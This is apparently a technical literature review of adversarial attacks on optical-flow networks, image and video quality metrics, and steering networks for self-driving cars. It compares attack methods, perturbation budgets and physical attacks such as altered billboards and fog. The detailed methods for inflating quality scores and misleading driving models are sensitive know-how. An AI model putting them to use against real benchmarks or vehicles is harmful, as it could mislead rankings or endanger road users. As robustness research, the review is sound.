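A later attack gives some evidence on the number of steps. In *CosPGD*, Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) ran PGD on RAFT with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, and signed steps of 0.01. They compared it with their own attack, which takes the same steps but weights each pixel's loss by how poorly the flow there matches the target. The table gives the remaining distance to zero flow in pixels. Sintel is a dataset made from an animated film.

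| Steps | PGD, KITTI | CosPGD, KITTI | PGD, Sintel (clean) | CosPGD, Sintel (clean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.7 | 20.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

I-FGSM's rule would stop the attack after three steps of 0.01, which add up to almost exactly the budget. On KITTI, continuing to 40 steps removed about two-thirds of the remaining distance. This supports the criticism of the stopping rule, although three coarse steps make a weaker attack than the ten finer ones in the earlier comparison.

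More steps alone don't seem to be enough, though. After 40 steps, PGD was still 7.3 pixels from zero flow. On the same network, PCFA got within 3.54 pixels with a typical change of only 0.005, about a sixth of PGD's limit. The two studies may have used different KITTI frames, but the gap is large.

Step size is one likely reason. Each signed step moved every colour value by 0.01, twice the typical total change PCFA needed. Steps that large can't reach a precise solution, which would explain why PGD made no progress on Sintel between 20 and 40 steps. Shrinking the steps towards the end, as Auto-PGD does, might help.

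PGD's loss also contributes to its disadvantage. With the same budget and the same signed steps, CosPGD reduced the distance on KITTI to 4.8 by weighting each pixel's loss. The weighting is a little odd for optical flow. It passes each flow vector through a softmax function, which turns the two components into positive numbers that sum to 1, and then compares directions. Zero flow becomes (0.5, 0.5), but so does any vector with equal components, such as (10, 10). By the published formula, a pixel moving diagonally at high speed therefore gets a weight of zero, as if it had already reached the target. A weighting based on the actual distance might work better.

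Agnihotri and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from the original study, using PCFA and an L2 version of CosPGD with the same norm and 20 steps each. They found that the two attacks performed very similarly. The table shows the average distance to zero flow on KITTI over three random seeds.

| Network | CosPGD, L2 version | PCFA |
|---|---|---|
| GMA | 28.69 | 28.67 |
| PWCNet | 19.13 | 18.96 |
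| RAFT | 29.09 | 29.17 |
| SpyNet | 9.00 | 9.01 |

The tie is weak evidence that signed-gradient methods can match PCFA at equal norm, because both attacks barely changed the output and would look equal whatever their merits. PCFA did much worse here than in its own paper, where it left RAFT's flow 3.54 pixels from the target. Here it left the flow 29.17 pixels away and moved it by less than 4 pixels. Agnihotri and colleagues say they used the original settings and don't explain the difference. A much smaller effective budget would produce this pattern, for example because of a mistake in scaling the colour values.

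### Universal perturbations

A perturbation made for one pair of frames was far more effective than a universal one. The table shows PCFA's distance to zero flow on KITTI at an ε of 0.005. A joint perturbation adds the same pattern to both frames, and a disjoint one adds a separate pattern to each.

| Perturbation | FlowNet2 | SpyNet | PWCNet | RAFT | GMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair of frames, disjoint | 3.22 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 3.76 | 3.59 |
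| One pair of frames, joint | 4.16 | 5.84 | 3.82 | 5.35 | 4.78 |
| Universal, disjoint | 22.03 | 14.57 | 19.13 | 28.88 | 28.49 |
| Universal, joint | 20.49 | 14.19 | 18.99 | 28.53 | 27.17 |

The universal perturbations reduced the distance between RAFT's flow and zero flow by only about 4 pixels, from 32.37. Schrodi and colleagues likewise concluded that flow networks are robust to universal attacks.

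The joint universal perturbations beat the disjoint ones on all five networks, which surprised Schmalfuss and colleagues. A joint perturbation is a disjoint one whose two halves are equal, so the best disjoint perturbation can never be worse. The search must therefore have missed better solutions. The same happened on PWCNet with perturbations made for a single pair of frames, so even PCFA's results are only a lower bound on how strong an attack can be within its perturbation budget.

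Schmalfuss and colleagues also compared PCFA's universal perturbations with the patch attack from *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019), which showed that altering less than 1% of an image can noticeably disturb the flow. They used a larger patch, 102 pixels across, which covers about 1.75% of a KITTI frame. PCFA moved the flow by 2.25 to 3.81 pixels, depending on the network, and the patch moved it by 0.76 to 1.38. They roughly estimated the patch's L2 norm at 0.8 to 8 times PCFA's, so a larger perturbation probably doesn't explain PCFA's stronger effect. But the patch also has to work at any position and angle, because it was designed for real-world use.

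#### Transfer between flow networks

How well universal perturbations transferred depended on the network they were made for. On KITTI, the perturbation made for SpyNet moved the flow of all five networks by 1.9 to 2.7 pixels. Those made for RAFT and GMA each moved the other network's flow by more than 3 pixels, but moved the flow of the remaining three networks by only 0.4 to 1.2 pixels. GMA builds on RAFT's design, so this fits the pattern in driving and EEG models, where attacks transferred best between networks with shared components or features.

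Perturbations transferred to RAFT much more strongly on Sintel. Those made for the other four networks changed RAFT's flow by 6.8 to 8.2 pixels, compared with 8.4 pixels for those made for RAFT itself.

### Accuracy against robustness

Schmalfuss and colleagues used PCFA to rank the five networks by robustness and compared the ranking with the networks' official accuracy scores. The most accurate networks, RAFT and GMA, were the least robust. SpyNet was the most robust and the least accurate, with FlowNet2 and PWCNet in between. The researchers conclude that flow networks face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

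The robustness score depends partly on how much motion a network predicts before the attack. If an attack erases the flow completely, the distance between the attacked and original flow equals the average length of the original vectors. A network that predicts little motion therefore can't get a bad score from a zero-flow attack, however vulnerable it is.

The published figures allow a rough correction. When an attack gets close to zero flow, the distance it has moved the output plus the distance remaining roughly equals the original motion. For RAFT the sum is 31.5 pixels, close to the measured 32.4. The robustness scores in the table come from the code page of Schmalfuss and colleagues, and the remaining distances come from the clipped version of the attack, which is slightly weaker.

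| Network | Robustness score, KITTI | Distance left to zero flow | Original motion (sum) | Share of motion left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 9.61 | 4.54 | 14.2 | 32% |
| PWCNet | 20.26 | 4.28 | 24.5 | 17% |
| FlowNet2 | 20.84 | 3.22 | 24.1 | 13% |
| GMA | 25.48 | 3.59 | 29.1 | 12% |
| RAFT | 27.75 | 3.76 | 31.5 | 12% |

SpyNet predicts less than half as much motion as RAFT on the same frames, which explains part of the gap between their scores of 9.61 and 27.75. SpyNet also resists the attack better, keeping about a third of its predicted motion. The other four networks lose 83% to 88% of theirs, so their scores differ mostly because they predicted different amounts of motion before the attack.

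The choice of target could also explain some of the link between accuracy and vulnerability, because a network that misses fast motion is less accurate but scores better under a zero-flow attack. The universal perturbations avoid this problem because they left most of the motion in place. Each shifted the flow of the network it was made for by between 2.25 pixels (SpyNet) and 3.81 pixels (GMA). SpyNet was still the most robust, but the largest shift was only 1.7 times the smallest, compared with 2.9 times in the main ranking. A target at a fixed distance from each network's own flow, such as 5 pixels to the right everywhere, would make the scores easier to compare.

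### Later benchmarks

*FlowBench* (Agnihotri, Caspary and colleagues, 2025) is now the largest study of robustness in optical flow. Its team, which includes researchers behind both PCFA and CosPGD, tested 57 trained models on three datasets with nine attacks and 23 kinds of image corruption, such as those caused by bad weather or a poor camera. The models that scored best on standard benchmarks consistently lacked reliability, which agrees with the 2022 ranking and rests on much broader evidence. But the benchmark compares networks rather than attacks, and there still seems to be no published rerun of PCFA and signed-gradient attacks in which both work as intended under the same norm and with the same number of gradients.

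Much of the other recent work uses "robustness" in a different sense, without an attacker searching for the worst case. *RobustSpring* (2025) measures how image corruptions affect flow networks, and *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024) includes corruptions that affect the two frames differently, making them harder to match. Bauer, Bruhn and Schmalfuss (2025), in *On the Generalization of Optical Flow*, study what happens when the test data differ from the training data.

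*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in the physical world. The attackers prepare a large number of adversarial examples in advance so that they can compute and display new ones in real time, without tampering with the victim's system.

Defences for optical flow remain fairly weak. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs no retraining. It shifts the input by a few pixels in several directions, computes the network's internal features for each shifted copy, then realigns the features and averages them. An attack's effect tends to differ between the copies, so averaging partly cancels it out. At best the method recovered 29.2% of the accuracy lost to attacks on optical flow, compared with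 71.9% for stereo matching, which estimates depth from two camera views.

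## Image and video quality scores: iterative and universal attacks compared

A no-reference quality metric is a network that scores how good an image or video looks without comparing it to an undistorted original. Engineers use these metrics to compare codecs (programs that compress video) and to tune image processing such as upscaling. A developer who can raise the score without improving the picture can climb a ranking unfairly.

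*Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2022) presented the first universal perturbations for such metrics, one for each of seven networks. *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues, 2023) then tested nine attacks on 15 metrics, two for videos and the rest for images. A white-box attack is realistic here because the organisers of public comparisons usually announce which metrics they use.

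### Nine attacks and their budgets

All nine attacks are designed to raise the score, so they need neither a target nor a random start. They minimise 1 − score/range, where the range is the difference between the metric's highest and lowest scores on a dataset.

| Attack | How it finds the perturbation | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One signed step per image | 10 |
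| I-FGSM | Ten signed steps per image | 10 |
| MI-FGSM | Ten signed steps with momentum | 10 |
| AMI-FGSM | The same, with a limit that depends on the image's quality | 10 |
| MADC | Eight signed steps that try not to raise the squared pixel error | About 2 |
| Korhonen and You's attack | Ten gradient steps, weighted towards textured areas | No stated limit |
| Cumulative-UAP | The average of one-step perturbations for many images | 5, 10 and 20 |
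| Optimised-UAP | One perturbation, adjusted with Adam over many images | 5, 10 and 20 |
| Generative-UAP | One perturbation, produced by a generator from random noise | 2, 4 and 8 |

The last three attacks are universal. Antsiferova and colleagues limited the first two of these to 25/255 and the generator to 10/255, and tested each perturbation at amplitudes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The table is based on the assumption that these amplitudes multiply the trained perturbation.

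The figure for MADC comes from its published pseudocode. The attack is supposed to keep the root mean square change within 10/255, or about 0.039, but its eight steps of 0.001 can move a pixel by at most 0.008, so the limit never takes effect.

AMI-FGSM's limit also hardly matters. It equals 1 divided by the image's score on NIQE, an older metric, so it is above 10/255 for any score below 25.5. The ten steps add up to only 10/255, so they stay within the limit for those images, and the results are almost the same as for MI-FGSM.

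Antsiferova and colleagues trained the universal perturbations on ordinary photographs and video frames. They tested all the attacks on 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, on short sequences of video frames, and on a high-definition video called "Blue sky".

### Putting the scores on one scale

A gain of 0.1 can mean different things on two metrics, even if both give scores from 0 to 1. If a metric spreads its scores evenly over that range, a gain of 0.1 moves an image past about a tenth of the others. If most scores lie between 0.4 and 0.5, the same gain can move an image past nearly all the others.

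Antsiferova and colleagues therefore converted every metric's scores to the scale of MDTVSFA, the metric that agreed best with human ratings. They used optimal transport, which in one dimension means matching percentiles, so the median score on each metric becomes the median on MDTVSFA. They then rescaled the scores so that those of unattacked images ran from 0 to 1.

The conversion is less reliable for attacked images whose scores are higher than any in the conversion network's training data. Some gains in the benchmark exceed 1, so their size partly reflects how the network extrapolates. However, Antsiferova and colleagues report that leaving out the conversion did not change the ranking of the metrics.

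They used five measures. In the formulas, f(x) is the score before the attack and f(x′) the score after it. The last column gives each measure's value for a single image whose score rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute gain | Average of f(x′) − f(x) | 0.20 |
| Relative gain | Average of (f(x′) − f(x)) / (f(x) + 1) | 0.13 |
| Robustness score | Average of log₁₀(max(1 − f(x′), f(x)) / \|f(x′) − f(x)\|) | 0.40 |
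| Wasserstein score | Area between the cumulative distributions of scores before and after | 0.20 |
| Energy distance score | Square root of twice the area under their squared difference | 0.63 |

The last two measures are negative if the average score falls. A higher robustness score means a more robust metric, while a higher value on any of the other four measures means a more successful attack.

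The robustness score penalises a metric as much for a fall in its scores as for a rise. The two distribution scores do not depend on which image received which score. If an attack raises one image from 0.3 to 0.8 and lowers another from 0.8 to 0.4, the Wasserstein score is only 0.05, although the two images have swapped ranks. Absolute gain is the easiest measure to interpret when the attacker wants higher scores, but rises and falls can cancel out in it too.

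### Comparing the attacks at similar budgets

Averaged over the three amplitudes, Optimised-UAP had a larger absolute gain than Generative-UAP on 13 of the 15 metrics, but it was allowed to change each pixel 2.5 times as much. Comparing Optimised-UAP at an amplitude of 0.4 with Generative-UAP at 0.8 brings the budgets much closer, to 10/255 and 8/255. The table gives the absolute gains over all test datasets.

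| Metric | FGSM (10) | I-FGSM (10) | MADC (2) | Optimised-UAP (10) | Generative-UAP (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| META-IQA | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| HYPER-IQA | −0.24 | 1.21 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| KonCept | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| FPR | 0.49 | 6.08 | 1.86 | 2.50 | 1.84 |
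| NIMA | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.64 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| WSP | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Linearity | −0.10 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| VSFA | 0.17 | 2.44 | 1.39 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| SPAQ | 0.16 | 1.37 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| TReS | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| MANIQA | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.19 |

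With similar budgets, Optimised-UAP leads on eight metrics and Generative-UAP on seven, so most of direct optimisation's apparent advantage came from its larger budget.

Making a separate perturbation for each image gives an attack a large advantage over using one universal perturbation. With the same perturbation budget of 10/255, I-FGSM beat Optimised-UAP on all 15 metrics, and it still led on nine when Optimised-UAP had twice the budget. MADC beat Optimised-UAP on ten metrics with about a fifth of the budget.

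Fitting the perturbation to each image isn't enough on its own, since a single signed step does that too and Optimised-UAP still beat it on ten metrics. On HYPER-IQA, one step lowered the average score by 0.24, while ten smaller steps with the same total budget raised it by 1.21. The gradient at the original image was evidently a poor guide to what happened 10/255 away. Momentum didn't help much, since plain I-FGSM did better than MI-FGSM on 13 metrics.

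I-FGSM might do even better with a longer search. It stops when its step sizes add up to the perturbation budget, a rule that Schmalfuss and colleagues criticised in optical flow attacks.

Cumulative-UAP's effect varied widely between metrics. At its largest amplitude it raised Linearity's scores by 1.39 but VSFA's by only 0.025. The method averages perturbations from different images, which partly cancel when they change a pixel in opposite directions. On some metrics the averaged perturbation may therefore have been far smaller than the limit allowed.

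### Universal and generated are separate properties

Generative-UAP's generator makes one universal perturbation. *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image Quality Metrics* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2023) presents FACPA, an attack whose generator makes a new perturbation for each image.

| | Direct search | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| One perturbation for all images | Cumulative-UAP, Optimised-UAP | Generative-UAP |
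| A new perturbation for each image | FGSM, I-FGSM, MADC | FACPA |

FACPA keeps every change within 10/255 and uses no discriminator. It trains on 10,000 photographs, and its loss is the negative of the metric's score. The table compares it with the universal perturbation from 2022 and two ten-step iterative attacks.

| Attack | Gain on Linearity | Gain on VSFA | Gain on MDTVSFA | Time per image |
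|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | 22.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% | 11 ms |
| FACPA | 32.0% | 30.6% | 40.3% | 15 ms |
| Korhonen and You | 21.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 990–4,750 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | 26.1% | 30.9% | 47.9% | 1,590–5,980 ms |

FACPA's gains were about 1.4 times those of the universal perturbation, and it took only 4 milliseconds more per image. This fits the benchmark's evidence that adapting to each image helps, although the universal perturbation's budget isn't stated in this comparison.

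The iterative attacks used a learning rate of 0.001. If no step moved a pixel by more than that, ten steps moved it by at most 0.01, about a quarter of FACPA's limit. One iterative attack still beat FACPA on VSFA, and the other beat it on MDTVSFA. FACPA's speed is an advantage, but the gains don't show that it finds better perturbations than an iterative search.

The times also exclude training. According to the benchmark's supplement, the best setting for training a universal perturbation is five passes over 6,000 images, which takes about 30,000 gradient evaluations. I-FGSM could perturb 3,000 images with that many evaluations.

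### Which metrics resisted

Antsiferova and colleagues found that every metric was vulnerable, but that MANIQA, META-IQA, NIMA, RANK-IQA and MDTVSFA were more robust than the others. Measured by absolute gain, MANIQA was the most robust and FPR the least.

MANIQA's lead depends on how the attacks are weighted in the average. The published averages are consistent with counting each universal result twice, probably because there were two training datasets. Universal perturbations then make up 18 of every 24 results. They usually lowered MANIQA's scores, which offset the large gains from attacks on individual images. Averaging only the six per-image attacks changes the ranking.

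| Metric | Gain, all attacks | Rank | Gain, per-image attacks | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.10 | 1 | 0.74 | 10 |
| NIMA | 0.17 | 2 | 0.64 | 6 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.18 | 3 | 0.43 | 1 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.26 | 6 | 0.44 | 2 |
| MDTVSFA | 0.28 | 7 | 0.49 | 3 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.52 | 11 | 0.61 | 4 |
| FPR | 2.59 | 15 | 4.19 | 15 |

The second ranking is also biased, because four of its six attacks are variants of signed steps. But an organiser worried about a determined cheat should still give it more weight than the published ranking. RANK-IQA does well in both.

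Antsiferova and colleagues noticed that the robust metrics often crop or resize the image before scoring it. This could weaken fine perturbations, but the metrics also differ in architecture and training data, so the benchmark can't show that cropping or resizing makes them robust.

### Visible damage

The benchmark measured damage mainly with SSIM, an older formula that compares the local structure of two images and gives 1 if they are identical. Its team did not ask people to look at the attacked images.

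Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024) present an attack called IOI in a paper of the same name. The attack starts with one signed step, then keeps only the high-frequency part of the perturbation and reduces it in smooth areas such as sky, where people notice noise most easily. They compared the damage from IOI and earlier attacks at a fixed gain and number of gradients.

For 12 short videos, 685 people watched pairs and chose the one that looked better. Every attack ran for one iteration per frame and had the same target gain on PaQ-2-PiQ. A higher viewer score means people chose the video more often.

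| Attack | SSIM | Viewer score |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.941 | 2.97 |
| FACPA | 0.887 | 0.87 |
| NVW (weights changes by local contrast) | 0.871 | 2.16 |
| Korhonen and You, one step | 0.855 | 2.06 |
| FGSM | 0.859 | 1.95 |
| AdvJND (weights changes by estimated visibility) | 0.848 | 1.76 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.809 | 0.19 |

FACPA ranked second on SSIM but second to last with viewers, well below a plain signed step. The universal perturbation came last on both measures. The two attacks that are quickest to apply were thus the easiest to see, but a benchmark that relies on SSIM would show this only for the universal perturbation.

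The equivalent tests on still images are fair for only one of the three metrics. On PaQ-2-PiQ, IOI and FGSM had almost the same gain, 7.3% and 7.4%, and IOI did less damage, with an SSIM of 0.950 against 0.884. On HYPER-IQA, IOI gained 7.9% and FGSM only 1.0%. The procedure for matching the gains made each rival attack stronger until the attack reached the target or stopped improving. According to the pseudocode, the procedure then returned the last attempt instead of the best one, which could give a rival both a smaller gain and a more damaged image than necessary.

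More steps reduced the damage further. With ten steps on PaQ-2-PiQ, IOI gained 13% and its SSIM rose to 0.965. Korhonen and You's attack had a slightly higher SSIM, 0.974, at the same gain. After 20 steps most of the methods were almost equal, so IOI's placement of the noise matters mainly when the attacker can compute only one gradient.

### One step on every frame

A video attacker with limited time can take one step on every frame or several steps on a few frames. Shumitskaya and colleagues tested this with I-FGSM on one video, comparing one step on every frame with two steps on every second frame, and so on up to ten steps on every tenth frame. Each version took about 3 seconds.

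One step on every frame gave the highest average score, and the gain fell steadily as the steps were concentrated on fewer frames. Suppose one step raises a frame's score by 10 points and ten steps raise it by 40. In a ten-frame video, one step on each frame raises the average by 10 points, while ten steps on a single frame raise it by only 4. When the computing time is fixed and the final score is an average, extra steps on one frame therefore take time away from attacking the others.

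### Transfer and defences

Perturbations made for one metric often lowered the scores of others. A signed step that raised PaQ-2-PiQ by 7.4% lowered HYPER-IQA by 8.8% and TReS by 14.9%. Shumitskaya and colleagues suggest that this happens because the metrics have different architectures and respond to different parts of an image. The noise also makes the image worse, so a metric that the attack doesn't fool should give it a lower score. In some cases the other metric's score rose, as when FACPA perturbations made for HYPER-IQA raised TReS by 9.5%.

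An organiser could therefore make cheating harder by using several metrics, though an attacker who knew all of them could attack them together. The more recent *SEGA* (2025) presents a black-box attack designed to transfer between no-reference metrics.

Simple changes to the video also weakened IOI. Its average gain on the 12 videos fell from 14.6% to 12.2% after compression, to 6.3% after a random crop, and to 1.0% after each frame was resized to 80% of its original size. A gain of 1% can still matter, because teams sometimes compete over gains of 0.1%. As with feature squeezing, an attacker who knew about the resizing could allow for it when computing the gradient.

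Shumitskaya and colleagues wrote in 2024 that there was not yet a robust no-reference metric, and that adversarial training and input cleaning made metrics less accurate. Researchers have since tried to build robustness into the metrics themselves, as in *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) and *BiRQA* (2026). The Moscow State University group that runs the MSU (2023) benchmark has extended it to more than 40 metrics, including some that compare an image with its original, and also runs a separate benchmark for defences.

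## Changing steering and speed across a whole drive

A car barely leaves its path when an attack alters a single camera frame. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres travels at 20 metres per second and its camera takes 20 frames a second. An attack turns the front wheels by an extra 0.25 degrees. If the attack affects one frame and nothing corrects the error, the car is about 8 centimetres off its path 2.5 seconds later. If it affects every frame during that time, the car is about 2 metres off.

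*On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) judges attacks over a whole drive rather than frame by frame. An attack succeeds if it moves the car more than 0.735 metres sideways on a highway within 2.5 seconds, the average driver's reaction time. The study compares simulated drives with and without the attack because human drivers don't always keep to the centre of the lane.

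The sideways drift in the example grows with the square of the speed, so an attack that also makes the car accelerate can do more harm than one that only changes its steering.

### One perturbation for a whole video

*UniAda* attacks networks that output both steering and acceleration. It appeared online in April 2026, although its manuscript number suggests a 2023 submission, and its newest rival also dates from 2023. Like the universal attacks that Deng and colleagues tested, it adds the same perturbation r to every image. For one frame x and one output f, its loss is

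(1/β)·exp(−s·(f(x + r) − f(x))/β),

where s is +1 to raise the output and −1 to lower it. The attack adds up this loss over all frames and both outputs, with a weight for each output. Because the loss depends on the signed deviation, its gradient isn't zero at the start, and the attack needs no random first step.

The exponential gives more weight to frames whose output has moved least or in the wrong direction. With the published setting of β = 2, this effect is small. The paper gives the models' steering outputs in radians, and a shift of 29 degrees (about 0.5 radians) lowers a frame's weight by only about 22%. The loss is then close to a simple sum of the deviations.

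At each update of the search, the attack increases the weight on steering or acceleration, depending on which output's loss has fallen by the smaller proportion since the start. Suppose the acceleration loss has fallen to 70% of its starting value and the steering loss to 90%. Dividing each by their mean gives 0.875 and 1.125. The attack raises these ratios to the tenth power, giving about 0.26 and 3.2, and adjusts the weights, which always add up to 1, so that steering contributes more to the next gradient and acceleration less.

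The full search makes 250 passes through the video in batches of five frames. After each batch it moves the perturbation along the average gradient and clips every change to the budget. This resembles an iterative signed attack, except that the steps follow the gradient itself rather than its sign.

#### Results on recorded videos

The researchers used 14 videos of 15 to 66 frames each, seven from the driving simulator CARLA and seven from real roads. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 out of 255 in the simulated videos and up to 5 in the real ones. Two of the attacked networks, CILR and CILRS, learned to imitate expert driving in CARLA. The researchers tested the third, MotionTransformer, on the real videos. It takes both camera images and optical flow as input.

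The table shows the average deviation to the right in degrees, followed by the average increase in the acceleration output, converted to km/h. Negative values mean the output moved opposite to the intended direction.

| Attack | Perturbation | CILRS | CILR | MotionTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAda | Shared | 29.2, 22.3 | 25.6, 19.6 | 3.54, 11.0 |
| UniAda with equal weights | Shared | 22.2, 21.9 | 22.6, 17.4 | 3.08, 1.13 |
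| DeepManeuver | Shared | 22.6, – | 17.0, – | 0.61, – |
| DeepBillboard | Shared | 20.1, – | 15.9, – | 1.13, – |
| Perturbation Attack | Per image | 16.6, 18.9 | 13.3, 15.0 | 2.69, 1.53 |
| FGSM | Per image | 1.00, 10.8 | 0.71, 7.44 | 1.10, −0.41 |

DeepManeuver and DeepBillboard normally alter a limited surface, such as a billboard, and target only steering. Here they could change the whole image, and all the attacks had the same maximum perturbation.

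UniAda moved CILRS's steering by at least 3.5 degrees on 96.3% of images and by at least 28 degrees on 45.4%. The paper's introduction gives the 96.3% figure without saying that it applies only to CILRS. UniAda moved the steering by at least 3.5 degrees on 90.5% of images for CILR and 33.5% for MotionTransformer. Two of the seven real videos account for much of MotionTransformer's average deviation. On the other five, UniAda moved the steering by 1.9 degrees on average.

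MotionTransformer may have been resistant partly because the researchers altered its camera images but left its optical flow input clean. An attacker who controls the camera would normally change both, since the flow is calculated from successive frames. The effect of changing both is hard to predict.

In this experiment, each perturbation is "universal" only across the frames of one video. UniAda made a separate perturbation for each video and tested it on the same frames used to find it. An attacker would need the video in advance, and the results don't show how well the perturbation works on the next stretch of road.

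#### Weak rivals

FGSM's low scores are poor evidence against signed gradient steps, because FGSM took a single step on each image while UniAda made 250 passes over every frame.

Combining two outputs in one signed step also makes the step less effective on at least one of them. Suppose raising a pixel increases the steering output at a rate of 0.1 but lowers the acceleration output at a rate of 1. With equal weights, acceleration determines the sign, so the step lowers the pixel and pushes the steering slightly the wrong way. If acceleration has the larger gradient at most pixels, its output rises while the steering changes largely cancel. This would explain why FGSM moved CILRS's acceleration output by 10.8 km/h but its steering by only 1 degree. A separate signed step for steering would be a simple way to test this explanation.

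UniAda's shared perturbation also beat the per-image Perturbation Attack on both outputs of all three networks. If the budgets were equal, the per-image search must have fallen short of the best possible result.

UniAda's search also failed to find the strongest attack on steering. When the researchers used the same algorithm to attack only CILRS's steering, the average deviation was 23.7 degrees, less than the 29.2 degrees it reached while also attacking acceleration. They conclude that the two goals help each other. That may be true of this search, but a perfect search for steering alone could use the perturbation found for both, so 29.2 degrees is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve within the budget.

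The changing weights seem to help. They improved the average on both outputs of every network, most clearly by raising MotionTransformer's acceleration shift from 1.13 to 11.0 km/h. The researchers ran each attack five times and found a significant improvement over equal weights in 30 of 42 comparisons. These tests show that the differences are repeatable on the chosen videos, but the differences may not hold on others.

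Perturbations made for CILRS had only a weak effect on CILR, so attacks evidently don't always transfer, even between driving networks with similar designs. The other attacks tested for transfer, DeepManeuver and Perturbation Attack, did no better overall.

### A generator that designs a billboard

An attacker who can't tamper with the camera might still change something in front of it. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) trains a generator to produce a roadside sign that misleads a steering network as the car approaches. The generator receives features from 20 video frames and outputs one sign image. During training, a geometric transformation places this image over the original sign in each frame, at the right size and angle.

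PhysGAN keeps AdvGAN's discriminator, which here compares the new sign with the original one. The steering part of the loss is

β·exp(−ℓ(f(X), f(X′))/β),

where X is the original video, X′ is the video with the new sign, and ℓ is an ordinary training loss such as squared error. UniAda borrowed this exponential form and added a direction. PhysGAN's version rewards a deviation either way.

Kong and colleagues compared PhysGAN with FGSM applied to the whole image and with PhysFGSM, which changes only the roadside sign. The table shows their squared errors over seven recorded scenes, converted to root mean square errors in degrees.

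| Steering network | PhysGAN | FGSM, whole image | PhysFGSM, sign only | Original sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 10.2 | 12.7 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Udacity Cg23 | 8.6 | 12.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Udacity Rambo | 9.0 | 12.8 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

FGSM had a higher squared error than PhysGAN in all 21 combinations of network and scene, but it could change the sky and the road, whereas PhysGAN changed only the signs. PhysGAN's result is more striking because its signs produced errors of 9 or 10 degrees while filling less than 1% of the first frame in every scene and at most about 8% of the last.

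PhysFGSM is a weak baseline because it takes one step using only the middle frame, while PhysGAN trains on all 20. A stronger baseline would optimise the sign's pixels directly over all the frames. PhysGAN's generator makes only one sign for a given scene, so it doesn't save computation by handling many inputs, as AdvGAN's does. It is an indirect way of optimising a single image, and a good direct search under the same limits could do at least as well.

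In a road test, the researchers printed the signs and drove past them at 20 miles per hour, filming from 70 feet away. They had trained the steering network on videos of the same approach. PhysGAN produced root mean square steering errors of 8.6 to 10.0 degrees across three networks, compared with 4.8 to 5.7 degrees for RP2, an optimisation attack designed for a single scene.

The errors grew as the sign filled more of the image. With an altered Apple Watch advertisement, they stayed below 8 degrees in the first ten frames and were between 11 and 14 degrees in the last seven. The advertisement pushed the steering in the same direction in all 20 frames, and an altered McDonald's sign pushed it in the opposite direction in all 20. The consistent direction matters because alternating errors would partly cancel as the car moved.

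In the physical test in *PhysGAN*, the steering error averaged about 4.8 degrees with the McDonald's sign and about 7.2 degrees with the Apple Watch sign. The paper's introduction describes 19.17 degrees as an average error, but that is the largest error on any frame with the McDonald's sign.

### Fog as an attack

Weather changes nearly every pixel of an image without changing the road. In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) trained generators to add fog that disrupts steering networks. They started with CycleGAN, which learns to convert one kind of image into another without matched pairs, and trained it on about 3,700 clear and 3,700 foggy road images. A second generator learned to remove the fog. Adding fog and then removing it should return the original image, which discourages the generators from changing the road.

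To make the fog misleading, they added the term

θ − |f(x′) − f(x)|,

where x′ is the foggy image and θ is the minimum deviation they wanted, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees. This term had a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary CycleGAN loss a weight of 0.8. When they raised the weight to 0.5, the image quality collapsed.

The formula doesn't enforce a minimum. Since θ is constant, it doesn't affect the gradient, and training rewards a larger deviation even beyond 0.5 radians. A hinge loss, max(0, θ − |f(x′) − f(x)|), would stop rewarding it at the threshold. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that θ = 0 damaged the images and θ = 1 slowed training. Under the published formula, these differences could only be due to chance, so the code may have used a different loss.

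The results also leave open how much of the effect comes from the attack and how much from fog in general.

| Steering network | Difference in output between ordinary and adversarial fog | Deviation under adversarial fog | After retraining on such fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPilot | 1.09 radians | 1.81 radians | 0.17 radians |
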